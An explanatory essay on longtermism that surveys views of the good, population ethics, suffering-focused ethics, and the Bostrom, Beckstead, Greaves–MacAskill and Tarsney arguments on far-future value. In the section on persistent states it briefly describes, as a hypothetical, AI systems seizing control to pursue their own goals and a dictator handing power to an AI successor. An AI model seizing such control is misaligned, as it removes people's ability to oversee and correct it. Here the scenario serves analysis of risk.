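# The long-future value argument, moral disagreement and the risks of maximising

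## What it means to rank futures and to maximise the good

Longtermism is the view that one of our most important moral tasks is to make the distant future go better. Its supporters point to how long humanity could last and how many people could one day live. Some go further and defend strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our most important present choices. Both views depend on judging some futures better than others, and philosophers disagree about what would make a future good. Some want as many happy lives as possible. Others would prefer fewer and richer lives, or would give up a great deal of happiness to prevent a little agony. Someone deciding whether to fund a clinic can mostly ignore these disagreements, but they matter to anyone trying to identify the best possible future and steer towards it, because what looks best on one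 view can look like a disaster on another.

### Ranking outcomes and choosing acts

A view of the good, or axiology, is a theory that ranks outcomes as better or worse. If two futures differ only in that a painful disease has died out in one of them, almost any view of the good ranks that future higher. Such a ranking does not settle what anyone ought to do. Vallentyne (2006) points out in *Consequentialism* that morality concerns both what is permissible and what is good or bad, and that two people can agree about which outcome is better while disagreeing about whether it is permissible to bring it about.

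The usual illustration is a case called Transplant, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*. Five patients will each die without a new organ. A sixth person, in hospital for routine tests, is a match for all five, and a surgeon could secretly kill that person to save the five. Five survivors look like a better outcome than one, but most people still think the surgeon must not operate. They accept a constraint, which is a limit on what one may do even to bring about a better outcome.

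Counting a killing as worse than a death is not enough to build the constraint into the ranking. It works for Transplant, since nobody kills the five if their organs simply fail. But suppose they need organs because someone tried to murder them. Letting them die would then result in five killings, while operating would result in only one. Most people still object to the operation, so they cannot just be trying to minimise killings. Some philosophers reply that the value of an outcome depends on who is judging it, so the surgeon can rank a world in which the surgeon kills someone lower than a bystander would. Philosophers lean towards constraints in such cases, but the question isn't settled. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, from a 2020 poll of philosophers, 56% of respondents opposed pushing a man off a footbridge to save five people on the track below, and 22% favoured it.

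Maximising means always choosing the option that scores highest on one measure of the good. Turri writes in *Satisficing* that on a maximising theory only the best is good enough, and anything less is wrong. Classical utilitarians were maximisers whose measure was pleasure minus pain. Suppose your old shoes are dirty but serviceable, and you could spend $100 on a new pair or give it to a charity that would use it to save a life. A maximiser has to give the money away, and faces the same choice again with the next $100. A satisficer can agree with the maximiser on every judgement about which outcomes are better, but thinks it is enough to choose one that is good enough, and so can buy the shoes after giving a fair amount elsewhere.

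Maximising the good also doesn't require calculating which act is best each time. Most utilitarians treat their principle as a standard for judging acts, and they often advise against applying it case by case, because people miscalculate. Similarly, investments are judged by their total return, but many investors may do best by buying an index fund and leaving it alone.

A moral theory that does not maximise the good still needs a view of the good. In *Population axiology*, Hilary Greaves argues that every plausible moral theory has one, because constraints and permissions to favour one's own projects cannot plausibly be so sweeping that the goodness of outcomes never counts. A few philosophers, including Philippa Foot, disagree.

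### Expected value

People choose acts rather than futures, and each act might lead to any of a large number of futures. The standard way to score an act under uncertainty is by its expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a lottery ticket costs $2 and has a one in ten million chance of winning $10 million. Its expected value is $10 million × 1/10,000,000, or $1, which is half its price. If the prize rises to $50 million at the same odds, the expected value rises to $5. Anyone who maximises expected money should now buy the ticket, although they will almost certainly lose. If prizes can grow without limit, then for any chance of winning above zero, some prize is large enough to make the ticket worth buying by this standard.

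Expected value also lets us judge a choice by what a person could reasonably have foreseen. If Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home and the bus crashes in a freak accident, the outcome is terrible, but buying the ticket was still a good choice.

Money comes in units and the value of a future does not, so the numbers have to come from somewhere. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, get them from gambles. On their definition, the best future is more than twice as good as some other future if a coin toss between the best future and near-term extinction would be better than getting the other future for certain. Put extinction at 0 and the best future at 1. If a certain future is exactly as good as a gamble with probability *p* of the best future and extinction otherwise, its value is

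*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*.

A future worth the same as a 60–40 gamble therefore scores 0.6. If someone would hardly ever risk extinction for something better, all decent futures score close to 1 on their view. Saying that a future "would lose 90% of the possible value" is a claim about which risks would be worth taking.

### What makes a life go well

Wellbeing is central to most views of the good. The Happier Lives Institute, in *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025), defines it as what is good for someone in itself, unlike things like wealth, which are good only as a means. Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into three families: hedonism, preference satisfaction (also called desire theory) and objective lists.

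For hedonists, a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. In the simplest version, a pleasure's value depends on its intensity and duration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* tests this with a soul in heaven who must choose between eighty years of rich human life and the life of an oyster, which feels only the faintest pleasure but can live as long as the soul likes. If the human life contains 1,000 units of pleasure a year and the oyster's contains a hundredth of a unit, the human total is 80,000, which the oyster overtakes after eight million years. Some hedonists accept that result, but many people would choose the human life over an oyster life of any length.

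A more famous objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give you whatever experiences you valued most, such as writing a great novel, without your knowing you were plugged in. In the PhilPapers survey, 77% of respondents would not enter and 13% would. This is strong evidence of what philosophers want, but weaker evidence of what is good for them. Hedonists can answer that pleasure comes most reliably to people who care about other things, so we should expect people whose lives are going well by hedonist standards to be reluctant to plug in.

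On a preference-satisfaction theory, wellbeing consists in getting what you want. This explains what is missing from life in the experience machine, since you wanted to write a novel and have not written one. Derek Parfit objected to simply adding up satisfied desires. He imagined a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but causes a fierce craving every morning, which you then satisfy. Every dose fulfils a strong desire, so adding them up implies that the addict's wellbeing keeps rising. One repair is to give more weight to desires about one's life as a whole, and another is to count only the desires a person would have if fully informed. Even then, John Rawls's example of the grass-counter remains difficult. She is a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. People who have followed the argument this far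 still disagree about whether that is the best life for her.

Objective-list theorists think that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for a person beyond any pleasure they bring or desire they satisfy. Critics find it elitist to tell people that something they neither enjoy nor want is good for them. A hybrid theory weakens this objection by counting the items on the list only when the person also enjoys or wants them.

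In ordinary life the three theories seldom pull apart, since friends tend to be pleasant company and most people want some.

### How many people, and which ones

A theory of wellbeing is a way to score individual lives. Ranking whole futures also requires a way to combine those scores, and futures differ in how many people ever live and who those people are. Population ethics studies these comparisons. Two imaginary worlds help illustrate its best-known theories. World A has ten billion people, each with wellbeing of 80. World Z has a trillion people, each with wellbeing of 1. On this scale, a life stops being worth living at 0.

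| View | How it scores a world | World A | World Z | Better world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Number of people × average wellbeing | 800 billion | 1,000 billion | Z |
| Average | Average wellbeing | 80 | 1 | A |
| Critical-level, with the level at 5 | Number of people × (average wellbeing − 5) | 750 billion | −4,000 billion | A |

The total view implies that Z is better, which is an instance of what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. This is the claim that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, there must be some much larger imaginable population that would be better, other things equal, even though its members' lives are "barely worth living".

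Philosophers long treated this as a reason to look for an alternative to the total view, but the alternatives have problems too. If a world has ten people at 100, adding one person whose life is so bad that it scores −10 lowers the average to 90, while adding ten people with good lives at 50 lowers it to 75. On the average view, then, it is better to create the one miserable person than the ten happy ones. This is the Sadistic Conclusion, and critical-level views imply it too. With the critical level at 5, one person at −10 subtracts 15 from the value of the world, while ten people at 2, whose lives are all worth living, subtract 30.

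Some philosophers have proposed a compromise, the variable-value view, which multiplies average wellbeing by a function of population size that rises steeply at first and then levels off. It behaves like the total view for small populations and like the average view for large ones. Since the function has a ceiling, a world of lives barely worth living can never score more than a small fixed amount. The view therefore avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, though it still implies the Sadistic Conclusion.

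Person-affecting views hold that what matters is how things go for particular people. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Many find this obvious. If a couple decide not to have a child who would have been happy, they do not seem to have made the world worse. But this idea is hard to turn into a ranking of futures. As Greaves recounts, John Broome showed a problem with taking "neutral" to mean "equally good". Adding a person with wellbeing 5 would be as good as adding nobody, and so would adding the same person with wellbeing 100. The two additions would then be equally good, but the second is plainly better. Counting only people who are alive now does not help either, because a future of bliss would then be no better than a future of torment if nobody in either had been born yet.

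Looking harder for a theory will not remove all these difficulties, because several authors have proved impossibility theorems. Each shows that no theory can satisfy every condition on some short list of attractive ones. These conditions include avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion and avoiding the Sadistic Conclusion. Greaves concludes that choosing a theory seems to mean choosing "which intuition one is least unwilling to give up". Abandoning consequentialism does not avoid the problem, because similar theorems hold for what one ought to choose as well as for what is better. Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion and its close relatives would, however, avoid the conflict in all the existing theorems.

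That may be why opinion on the repugnant conclusion has softened. In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Zuber, Venkatesh and 27 co-authors agree that a theory is not inadequate just because it implies the conclusion. They differ over why. Some distrust the intuition against it, since nobody can really picture such large numbers, and a reader asked to imagine a life barely worth living may well imagine a bad one. The statement does not endorse the total view, and several signatories would reject some of the arguments in it.

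### Giving suffering priority

All the scores so far let happiness make up for suffering at a fixed rate. Suffering-focused views reject that. According to the *Suffering-Focused Ethics (SFE) FAQ*, they all give suffering higher ethical priority than happiness. Adding a thousand people in torment to world A, at −1,000 each, lowers the total of 800 billion by a million, or about one part in 800,000. For someone who believes that no amount of happiness can counterbalance torment, the same addition makes a wonderful future worse than an empty world.

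Most views that give priority to reducing suffering are pluralistic and leave room for other values, as the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016) stresses. The strictest view, negative utilitarianism, judges acts only by how much pain and other bad things they lead to. One objection is that this would make painlessly killing everyone a good deed.

In one example from that essay, you can either create a million happy beings on one planet or rescue a thousand miserable beings who already exist on another. Many people would rescue the thousand. The example does not isolate suffering, because anyone who is neutral about making happy people would choose the same way. A case about Buddhist monks avoids this problem because all of them already exist. A thousand monks are meditating contentedly in a temple that is about to collapse. You can't save them, but you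 could release a drug that would make their last ten minutes euphoric. To many people this seems nice but not very important. Some of that reaction may come from the small stakes, which add up to about a week of bliss for one person. But if the button would instead plunge a thousand mildly uncomfortable people into agony for ten minutes, nobody would think that unimportant. The stakes are no larger in time or numbers, so the difference in reaction is evidence that people weigh suffering more heavily than happiness, at least at the extremes.

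### Whether any ranking is correct

People who disagree about wellbeing, population or suffering may also disagree about what kind of dispute they are having. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. Moral anti-realists deny this, either because they think no moral claims are true or because they think the truth of moral claims depends on people's attitudes.

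The case for putting the far future first depends on three questions. Does the far future hold so much of the value at stake that it should dominate our choices now? If so, is it safe for anyone to maximise the good when people disagree about what it is? And is there a right answer to that disagreement?

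## The argument that the far future holds almost all value

Longtermists, as Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad explain in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), think thousands or even millions of years ahead, whereas calls for long-term thinking about climate change or poverty usually look ahead a few decades. They start from the claims, which many people would accept, that happiness and pain matter just as much whenever they occur and that a vast number of people may live after us. If something we do now could change how those people's lives go, or whether they exist, most of what is at stake in our choices may lie centuries ahead.

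### Counting people equally whenever they live

The Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick defended equal concern for future people in *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874. Sidgwick (1907) held that utilitarians should count the happiness of every being that can feel pleasure or pain and that our conduct affects. He thought the date of a person's life made no difference, so posterity deserves as much concern as our contemporaries, except insofar as we are less sure how our acts will affect it.

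Many economists give future benefits less weight, partly for the uncontroversial reason that we expect to be richer later and an extra pound does less for a richer person. But some also count a benefit for less merely because it comes later, which they call pure time preference. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, test this with a choice between saving one person from torture ten years from now and saving two people from torture a hundred years from now. If nothing else depends on the choice, they think it is clear that you should save the two. Even a pure time preference of 1% a year would require you to save the one instead.

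### Losing the last one per cent

Parfit (1984) brought the size of the future into the argument at the end of his book *Reasons and Persons*. He compared three outcomes:

1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population.
3. A nuclear war that kills everyone.

Most people, he believed, see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. If only the deaths matter, they are right, since that step kills 99 times as many people as the step from 99% to 100%. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater". The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If that whole possible history lasted a single day, everything so far would have taken less than half a second. A war that kills 99% leaves people who might go on to live out the rest of the day. (The comparison does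 assume that the survivors would recover.)

Parfit expected two different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would point to the happiness that extinction would prevent, and Sidgwick had called the destruction of mankind the greatest of all conceivable crimes. Other people think a mere sum of happiness has little value and care more about science, art and progress towards a just world. They would also think extinction extremely bad, because the highest achievements of these kinds probably lie in future centuries. So the conclusion doesn't depend on hedonism or the total view. But Parfit was comparing outcomes, and someone could accept his comparison and still think extinction is too unlikely, or too hard to prevent, to affect what anyone should do today.

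### Why safety matters more than speed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put numbers on what humanity could lose. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, began with the cost of delay. Stars are burning fuel that an advanced civilisation could use to support worthwhile lives, so each year before humanity settles space is a year of lost lives. To estimate the loss, he took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, to contain about 10^13 stars (a 1 followed by 13 zeros). A computer drawing on the whole output of a star might perform 10^42 operations a second, and simulating one human mind might take 10^17. Then

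10^13 × 10^42 ÷ 10^17 = 10^38

minds could run at once. Bostrom therefore put the loss at about 10^38 lives for each century of delay, or about 10^29 a second. Readers who doubt that a computer could have experiences can use his biological estimate instead. With ten billion people around each star, the loss is still more than 10^13 lives a second, or over ten trillion.

Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should put their efforts into reducing the risk of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Developing technology faster would also do enormous good on this argument, because reaching the stars one second sooner would create more lives than any charity could hope to save. But reducing the risk matters more, because galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays we could realistically cause or prevent last for years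 or decades. Suppose a settled supercluster would flourish for a billion years. Arriving ten million years late would lose 1% of that, and a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of never arriving would lose just as much in expectation. People may well be able to change that chance by a percentage point, but they can't make settlement happen ten million years sooner.

Bostrom argued that many people who are not utilitarians should agree. They could value friendship, noble character or beauty as well as pleasure, as long as some significant part of what they value keeps adding up as more people enjoy it. The conclusion changes for someone who cares only about people who already exist or will exist anyway. On that view, extinction in 2003 would have cut about 40 years from each of six billion lives, a loss Bostrom placed in the same broad range as those from poverty and disease. The stakes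 become astronomical again if people alive today have even a 1% chance of living long enough to enjoy a settled galaxy. But then how soon that happens also matters, since they have to survive until it does.

### Scoring history a century at a time

Bostrom's figures depend on settling a supercluster, and most readers will find that hard to take seriously. Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, a doctoral dissertation, tried to show exactly what one has to assume. Nick Beckstead imagined a computer program that divides the history of the world into long periods, such as centuries, gives each period a score, and uses the scores to estimate the value of the whole. He made four assumptions about how it should work:

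- How much a good century adds to history does not depend on how other centuries went.
- A century in which people live good lives is better than an empty one.
- A century's value does not depend on when it happens.
- An uncertain prospect is worth its expected value.

Beckstead defended the assumption that centuries count independently with a story. World leaders decide, mainly for the sake of future generations, to build a system that could deflect an asteroid. Scientists then discover that life on Earth came from an ancient people, now in an unreachable region of space, who were very numerous and had wonderful lives. It would be odd for the leaders to respond that the universe has already had plenty of value and that the system is now much less important. But they should reason this way if good lives add less value the more of them there have already been.

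Next he estimated how long humanity might last. He thought anyone who put the chance of surviving for a billion years below 1% would be claiming to know too much. If humanity does last that long, he gave it at least a 1% chance of spreading to other stars and surviving for 100 trillion years. The expected duration is then at least

1% × 1% × 100 trillion years = 10 billion years.

Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million adds 10,000 expected years, or a hundred centuries. A victory over disease and poverty that made this century go twice as well would be worth one extra century, so the small reduction in risk would be a hundred times better, setting aside any lasting effects of the victory.

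Nearly all of those 10 billion years come from the one in ten thousand chance of lasting 100 trillion years. Without that chance, a 1% chance of lasting a billion years gives 10 million expected years, and cutting the risk by one in a million adds only ten years, a tenth of the value of making this century go twice as well. Beckstead thought his 1% was too low, and humanity may be able to cut the risk by far more than one in a million. But at his cautious figures, cutting the risk is worth more than improving this century only if the chance of space settlement is included.

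Unlike Bostrom, Beckstead did not conclude that reducing existential risk should be the single goal. A small change in values or institutions could also persist. People still type on the QWERTY keyboard because so many learned to use it, and the US Constitution could easily have been different but is now hard to amend. If a change like that made the whole future 1% better, it would be worth about as much as removing a 1% risk of losing the future. Beckstead called these lasting shifts trajectory changes, and he thought people might bring them about through better education or moral upbringing as well as through targeted projects. He claimed only that his thesis could well be true and that most thoughtful people give it too little credence.

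### What strong longtermism claims

Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill gave the argument its best-known form in *The case for strong longtermism* (2021). They distinguish a thesis about how good our options are from a thesis about what we ought to do. Axiological strong longtermism is the thesis that, in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good in the far future than in the near future. Deontic strong longtermism is the thesis that we ought to choose an option of this kind.

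They count everything more than about a century away as the far future. They judge options by what people could know at the time, and measure benefits against wasting the money. The important decisions they discuss are how a society or a philanthropist should spend money that could go to any cause, and which career someone should choose. They accept that near-term benefits, such as saving a child from malaria, can be large, but claim that some other benefits are many times larger.

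To defend the thesis about value, they use what they call the benefit ratio. They need to show that the largest far-future benefit available without net harm to the near future is many times the largest near-future benefit available. Suppose the best near-future benefit scores 1 and the best such far-future benefit scores 100. The best option overall must then score at least 100. Any option within 10% of it must score at least 90, and since at most 1 of those points can come from the near future, at least 89 must come from the far future. Someone looking for a near-best option can therefore start by considering only far-future effects.

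As a rough upper limit on near-future benefits, Greaves and MacAskill use insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life for around $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They admit that some more speculative project might do better, and they leave aside campaigns against factory farming to avoid comparing species. Whether $100 could do much more good than that for people living more than a century from now depends on how many people to expect and whether anything we do now could still affect them.

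### How many people to expect

Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley offer a deliberately cautious calculation. Suppose humanity has a 0.1% chance of surviving for the billion years until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, and that ten billion people are born each century, or 100 million a year. The expected number of future people is

0.001 × 1,000,000,000 years × 100,000,000 births a year = 10^14,

or 100 trillion. About ten billion of them would be born in the next hundred years, which is one in ten thousand. Suppose a project then makes it more likely, by one in a million, that this population gets to exist. It is worth

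10^14 ÷ 1,000,000 = 10^8,

or 100 million lives in expectation. The project will almost certainly make no difference, and its value comes entirely from the slight chance that it makes an enormous one.

A small chance of a huge future population can outweigh a large chance of none. A 50% chance that nobody lives after us only halves the expected number of future people. But suppose we expect ten billion people a century for a million years, and then assign a 1% chance to a trillion people a century for 100 million years. That 1% chance makes the expected number about a hundred times larger.

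Greaves and MacAskill estimate the number of future lives in several scenarios. There would be 10^14 if humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, 10^36 if it fills the Milky Way, and 10^45 if the Milky Way's inhabitants include conscious digital beings. Someone who gives the 10^36 scenario a probability of 0.01% should expect at least 10^32 future lives. Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate of the expected number is at least 10^24. To avoid relying on tiny probabilities of speculative scenarios, they also run their calculations with 10^18 and with 10^14. The 10^14 figure leaves out space settlement and digital minds.

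### States that last

A large future gives us a reason to act only if we can affect it. The effects of most choices seem to fade or become impossible to trace. If they fade quickly enough, near-future effects will usually matter most, even in an enormous future. Greaves and MacAskill accept that this is true of some decisions, but reply that the world can enter persistent states, which tend to last an extremely long time once they begin.

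Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley compare this to a golf ball that the wind is blowing around a green. While the ball is on the grass, it keeps moving, and a small push soon makes no difference. If it drops into a hole, it stays there, so a push that changes which hole it falls into has a lasting effect. Extinction is the clearest example of a hole, since humanity would almost certainly not evolve again. Survival is also persistent, though less so, and most people think it is better than extinction.

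Artificial intelligence could create other persistent states. Greaves and MacAskill describe a future in which AI systems far more capable than people seize control and pursue goals of their own, and another in which a dictator uses such systems to crush all opposition and then hands power to an AI successor with the same ideology. Software can copy itself and does not age, so either regime might last as long as civilisation does. These futures could still contain huge numbers of people or digital minds, whose lives might go well or badly depending on the goals of whoever or whatever was in charge.

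For each kind of risk, Greaves and MacAskill estimate how much good $100 would do, expressed as an equivalent number of lives saved:

| Use of $100 | If we expect 10^24 future lives | If we expect 10^18 | If we expect 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety research and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
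| Bednets, near-future benefits only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

With 10^24 or 10^18 expected lives, all three projects beat bednets. With 10^14, only AI work does, while pandemic spending does slightly worse than bednets and asteroid detection does far worse. The AI figure has the least evidence behind it. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe within a century, below the 1–10% that experts tended to give, and guess that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. They acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence on how much good the spending would do. The AI figure would fall below the bednet figure if someone expected only 10^14 future lives, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.001%, and thought that $1 billion would remove only 0.001% of that risk. The $100 would then save 0.001 lives. Greaves and MacAskill regard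 that combination as unreasonable, but say that the issue is contentious.

Such estimates can vary widely, and the two for asteroids differ by a factor of about 8,000 even though both assume 10^14 future people. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley use an older estimate that a $20 billion deflection system would halve a one-in-a-million risk of an extinction-level impact this century. That comes to $400 per life saved, ten times as cost-effective as bednets. The figure in the table, also from 2021, is over $3 million per life. It is based on a much smaller remaining risk of impact, because astronomers have already found most of the largest asteroids. The calculation also assumes that such an impact would have a 1% chance of causing extinction, and that preparing for it would lower that chance by a twentieth.

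If none of these projects is good enough, Greaves and MacAskill say society could still pay for research into which projects would work, or invest money until a better opportunity appears. The argument would therefore fail on the grounds that we are unable to influence the far future only if it were nearly certain that no worthwhile project exists now, that none will appear later, and that research would not find one. This makes their position harder to refute but also less informative, because someone could accept it without knowing of anything useful to do for the far future except study it.

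### How much of the argument needs utilitarianism

Greaves and MacAskill present their case using the total view and expected value, then test whether it holds without some of those assumptions. Caution about risk seems to strengthen the case, since the projects it supports guard against catastrophes. Giving extra weight to people who are badly off makes little difference.

Population ethics matters more, because on a person-affecting view an early extinction harms nobody who would have lived later, so preventing it loses most of its far-future value. Preventing extinction also loses that value for someone who expects future lives to be bad on the whole. In both cases Greaves and MacAskill turn to AI. If a large population will exist whether or not things go well, nearly every view implies that it is better for those people to flourish than to suffer. The conclusion therefore holds despite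 disagreement about population ethics, but for anyone who holds one of these two views it rests mainly on the AI estimates.

Pure time preference would defeat the argument. At a rate of 1% a year, an endless stream of equal annual benefits is worth only about a hundred times one year's benefit. With 100 million births a year, even an endless future would count for about ten billion lives, rather than the 100 trillion in the cautious estimate. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would then be worth 10,000 lives instead of 100 million. Greaves and MacAskill point out that almost all moral philosophers reject pure time preference. Economists are more divided. In one survey of academic experts on discounting, 38% agreed that the rate of pure time preference should be zero.

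The case also depends on value continuing to grow as good lives are added. Beckstead's asteroid story supports this, but some people hold a bounded view, on which value can never rise above some limit. They need not accept that a future with a trillion times as many happy people is close to a trillion times better. The authors themselves name three weak points: the cost-effectiveness figures, our cluelessness about the distant effects of our actions, and whether it is fanatical to chase tiny chances of enormous value.

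### From value to duty

Even if helping the far future does the most good, it might not be a duty. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley imagine a child who asks you to wade into a shallow pond to fetch a football. You may refuse, even if you judge that the child's pleasure would outweigh the nuisance of ruining your clothes. If the child were drowning, you would have to wade in, because you could do much more good for the same nuisance.

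Greaves and MacAskill turn this thought into their stakes-sensitivity argument:

1. When the stakes are very high, no serious moral constraint is in the way, and the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor, one ought to choose an option that is close to the best.
2. The most important decisions people face today meet these conditions.
3. So in those decisions, one ought to choose an option that is close to the best.

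If axiological strong longtermism is true, the near-best options are those that do most for the far future, and deontic strong longtermism follows. Non-consequentialists can accept the first premise. It allows that some acts, such as torture, may be wrong whatever the stakes, and that a parent may always be allowed to save their own child. It rules out only views on which the stakes never matter, such as Kant's view that one must not lie even to save a friend's life.

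The second premise is most convincing for someone who has already decided how much to give to charity and is only choosing where to send it. Donating to pandemic preparedness rather than bednets costs the donor no more. It is less clear how much someone should give in the first place, or how much a government should spend. Greaves and MacAskill leave open how great a sacrifice morality can demand, but think that rich countries and most people in them are nowhere near the limit. They also deny that the argument could justify atrocities, because constraints against these are much closer to absolute. There is also almost always another way to achieve a similar long-term good, just as France could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror.

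Some philosophers deny that small benefits to a vast number of people can add up to a duty. Each future person gains only a minute increase in their chance of a good life. Greaves and MacAskill reply that a Briton who could fight in the Second World War, or a citizen who could vote, would also make only a tiny difference to each other person but may still have a duty to act. They concede in a footnote that none of their examples involves giving up a chance to save many identified people. This difference is important because the first premise concerns the donor's sacrifice, whereas moving money away from bednets mainly harms people who may die of malaria. Anyone who thinks those people have a stronger claim to help can accept the drowning-child case and still reject the conclusion.

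### Minimal and expansive longtermism

Accepting this argument might change very little about how most people live, or almost everything. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, point out that the usual argument for longtermism relies on a short list of dangers from technologies such as nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and AI. It most directly supports minimal longtermism, the view that it is extremely important, for the sake of the far future, for philanthropists, talented people choosing careers and some policymakers to direct significantly more resources to reducing those dangers.

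Expansive longtermism goes further than minimal longtermism in three ways. First, it claims that there are many different ways to make the far future much better, well beyond reducing a few technological risks. Second, it claims that far-future effects determine which option has the highest expected value in nearly every decision that nearly anyone makes, whereas a minimal longtermist can ignore the far future when choosing breakfast. Third, it claims that all this would stay true for decades even if society spent vastly more on the far future, perhaps over half of world GDP. Minimal longtermism allows that the best opportunities might run out once spending reaches, say, 2%.

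Greaves and Tarsney think expansive longtermism may be true, but they find the arguments for it weaker and more speculative. One such argument is that faster economic growth would make humanity safer by shortening the period in which dangerous technology exists without good defences. But growth could also bring powerful AI sooner, before the governments and companies building it have acquired better values, so Greaves and Tarsney can't tell whether faster growth would reduce or increase risk. They are more hopeful about education and forecasting, which could help people notice dangers earlier and demand better policies. Beckstead's hopes for better schooling and moral upbringing are also more speculative.

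If only minimal longtermism is true, it may be clearer to talk about reducing technological risks than about improving the far future, since the broader label could lend credibility to hopeless projects. Minimal longtermism also avoids some conclusions that put people off, such as that it would be better to devote 80% of world GDP to the far future even though this would leave people alive now much worse off. Greaves and MacAskill's own case depends on how little people were doing to improve the far future when they wrote. They note that the only major foundation focused on the risks from advanced AI was spending less than $30 million a year on them. They are not sure strong longtermism would still be true if the world already spent 10% of its GDP on the best long-term projects.

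## Whether anyone can predict or shape the far future

Longtermist estimates multiply a very large number of future lives by a very small change in how likely those lives are to happen or to go well. Some critics grant that the future may be vast, and many of them also grant the total view and expected value, but they think longtermists have got the size of that change wrong or cannot know it. G. E. Moore raised this doubt in 1903, when he wrote that nobody who weighs consequences rationally would rely on a forecast more than a few centuries ahead.

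### Influence that fades

Tarsney (2023), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, gives several reasons to share Moore's doubt. Experts who forecast politics and economics often do little better than chance, and their accuracy falls as they look further ahead. Tiny differences in a complex system can grow into large ones. It is also hard to find anyone in history who correctly predicted the effects of their actions centuries later. Tarsney thinks we are limited more by ignorance than by lack of power. Someone who knew the true odds of every possible act's outcomes could write a book of instructions for the world's leaders, with enough new theorems and correct predictions in it to persuade them to obey.

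To find out how much our ignorance matters, Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes would produce about 10,000 quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, each equivalent to a year of life in good health. Research on pandemics might instead help humanity survive the next thousand years. Tarsney supposes that if everyone worked on nothing else for all that time, they could raise the chance of survival by at least one percentage point. A million dollars hires ten people for a year, which is about two trillionths of all that work, so it raises the chance by

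1% × 2 × 10^−12 = 2 × 10^−14,

or two in a hundred trillion. Tarsney thinks this is almost certainly far too low, and uses it to make things hard for longtermism.

After those thousand years, something may happen that leaves the world the same whether or not anyone made the grant. A later catastrophe could destroy the civilisation that the grant helped to save. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species could evolve here or arrive from elsewhere and take our place. Tarsney assumes that such events happen at a constant rate of *r* per year. The chance that none has happened after *t* years is then *e*^(−*rt*), so the expected benefit shrinks by a fixed proportion every year. The arithmetic is the same as for pure time preference, but here later benefits are discounted because they are less likely to depend on us, even though they matter just as much.

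If humanity never leaves the solar system, the calculation is short. Suppose people on Earth go on living 6 billion QALYs a year. The grant's expected contribution is

6 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^−14 = 0.00012 QALYs a year,

and on average it lasts for 1/*r* years. To match the 10,000 QALYs from public health it has to last for about 83 million years, so *r* must be below roughly 1.2 in a hundred million. Tarsney finds this extremely demanding, since the yearly chance that another intelligent species evolves on Earth could be higher than that by itself. But the threshold depends heavily on the cautious inputs. If the grant improved the odds of survival by one in ten billion, and the solar system came to support a hundred times as much value as it does now, the grant would win at any rate below 0.6% a year.

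Settling other stars makes a bigger difference. Tarsney imagines people setting out in a thousand years' time at a tenth of the speed of light, and an average of 300 million people living around each star they reach. The number of stars within reach grows with the cube of time. On these assumptions, the grant does more good than the public health programmes if *r* is below about 0.000135 a year, or one nullifying event every 7,400 years. At one event every 10,000 years it does about three times as much good as the programmes, and at one every 100,000 years about 33,000 times as much.

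Nobody knows what *r* is, or whether people will ever settle the stars, and Tarsney argues that it is a mistake to work from a single figure. He thinks it would be overconfident to give space settlement less than a one-in-a-thousand chance or, if it happens, to give less than a one-in-a-thousand chance to a rate as low as one event per million years. Together, these minimums give a one-in-a-million chance that both are true. In that case, the grant would do about 47 million times as much good as public health, so even at those odds its expected good is about 47 times as great.

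Tarsney therefore concludes that longtermism survives the challenge for anyone who maximises expected value, but he is uneasy that the case may rest on tiny probabilities. On his cautious figures, the grant's whole advantage could depend on a string of assumptions with a joint probability of 10^−18 or less. Someone more optimistic about the grant, the stars and long-run stability might be relying on a chance nearer one in a hundred million. One of the paper's reviewers thought the chance of very fast settlement, or of stars surrounded by computers running happy minds, might be as low as 10^−1000. Tarsney called that overconfident but admitted that the evidence doesn't settle it. Better forecasting can't determine whether anyone should act on chances this small.

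For longtermists who accept its conclusion, the model also implies that most of the value they can affect lies within thousands or millions of years, rather than billions, unless *r* is extremely low. *r* is probably higher for a reform of institutions or values than for human survival, because later generations can undo a reform, or would have made it anyway. That counts against Beckstead's hope that small changes in values or institutions might be worth as much as preventing extinction.

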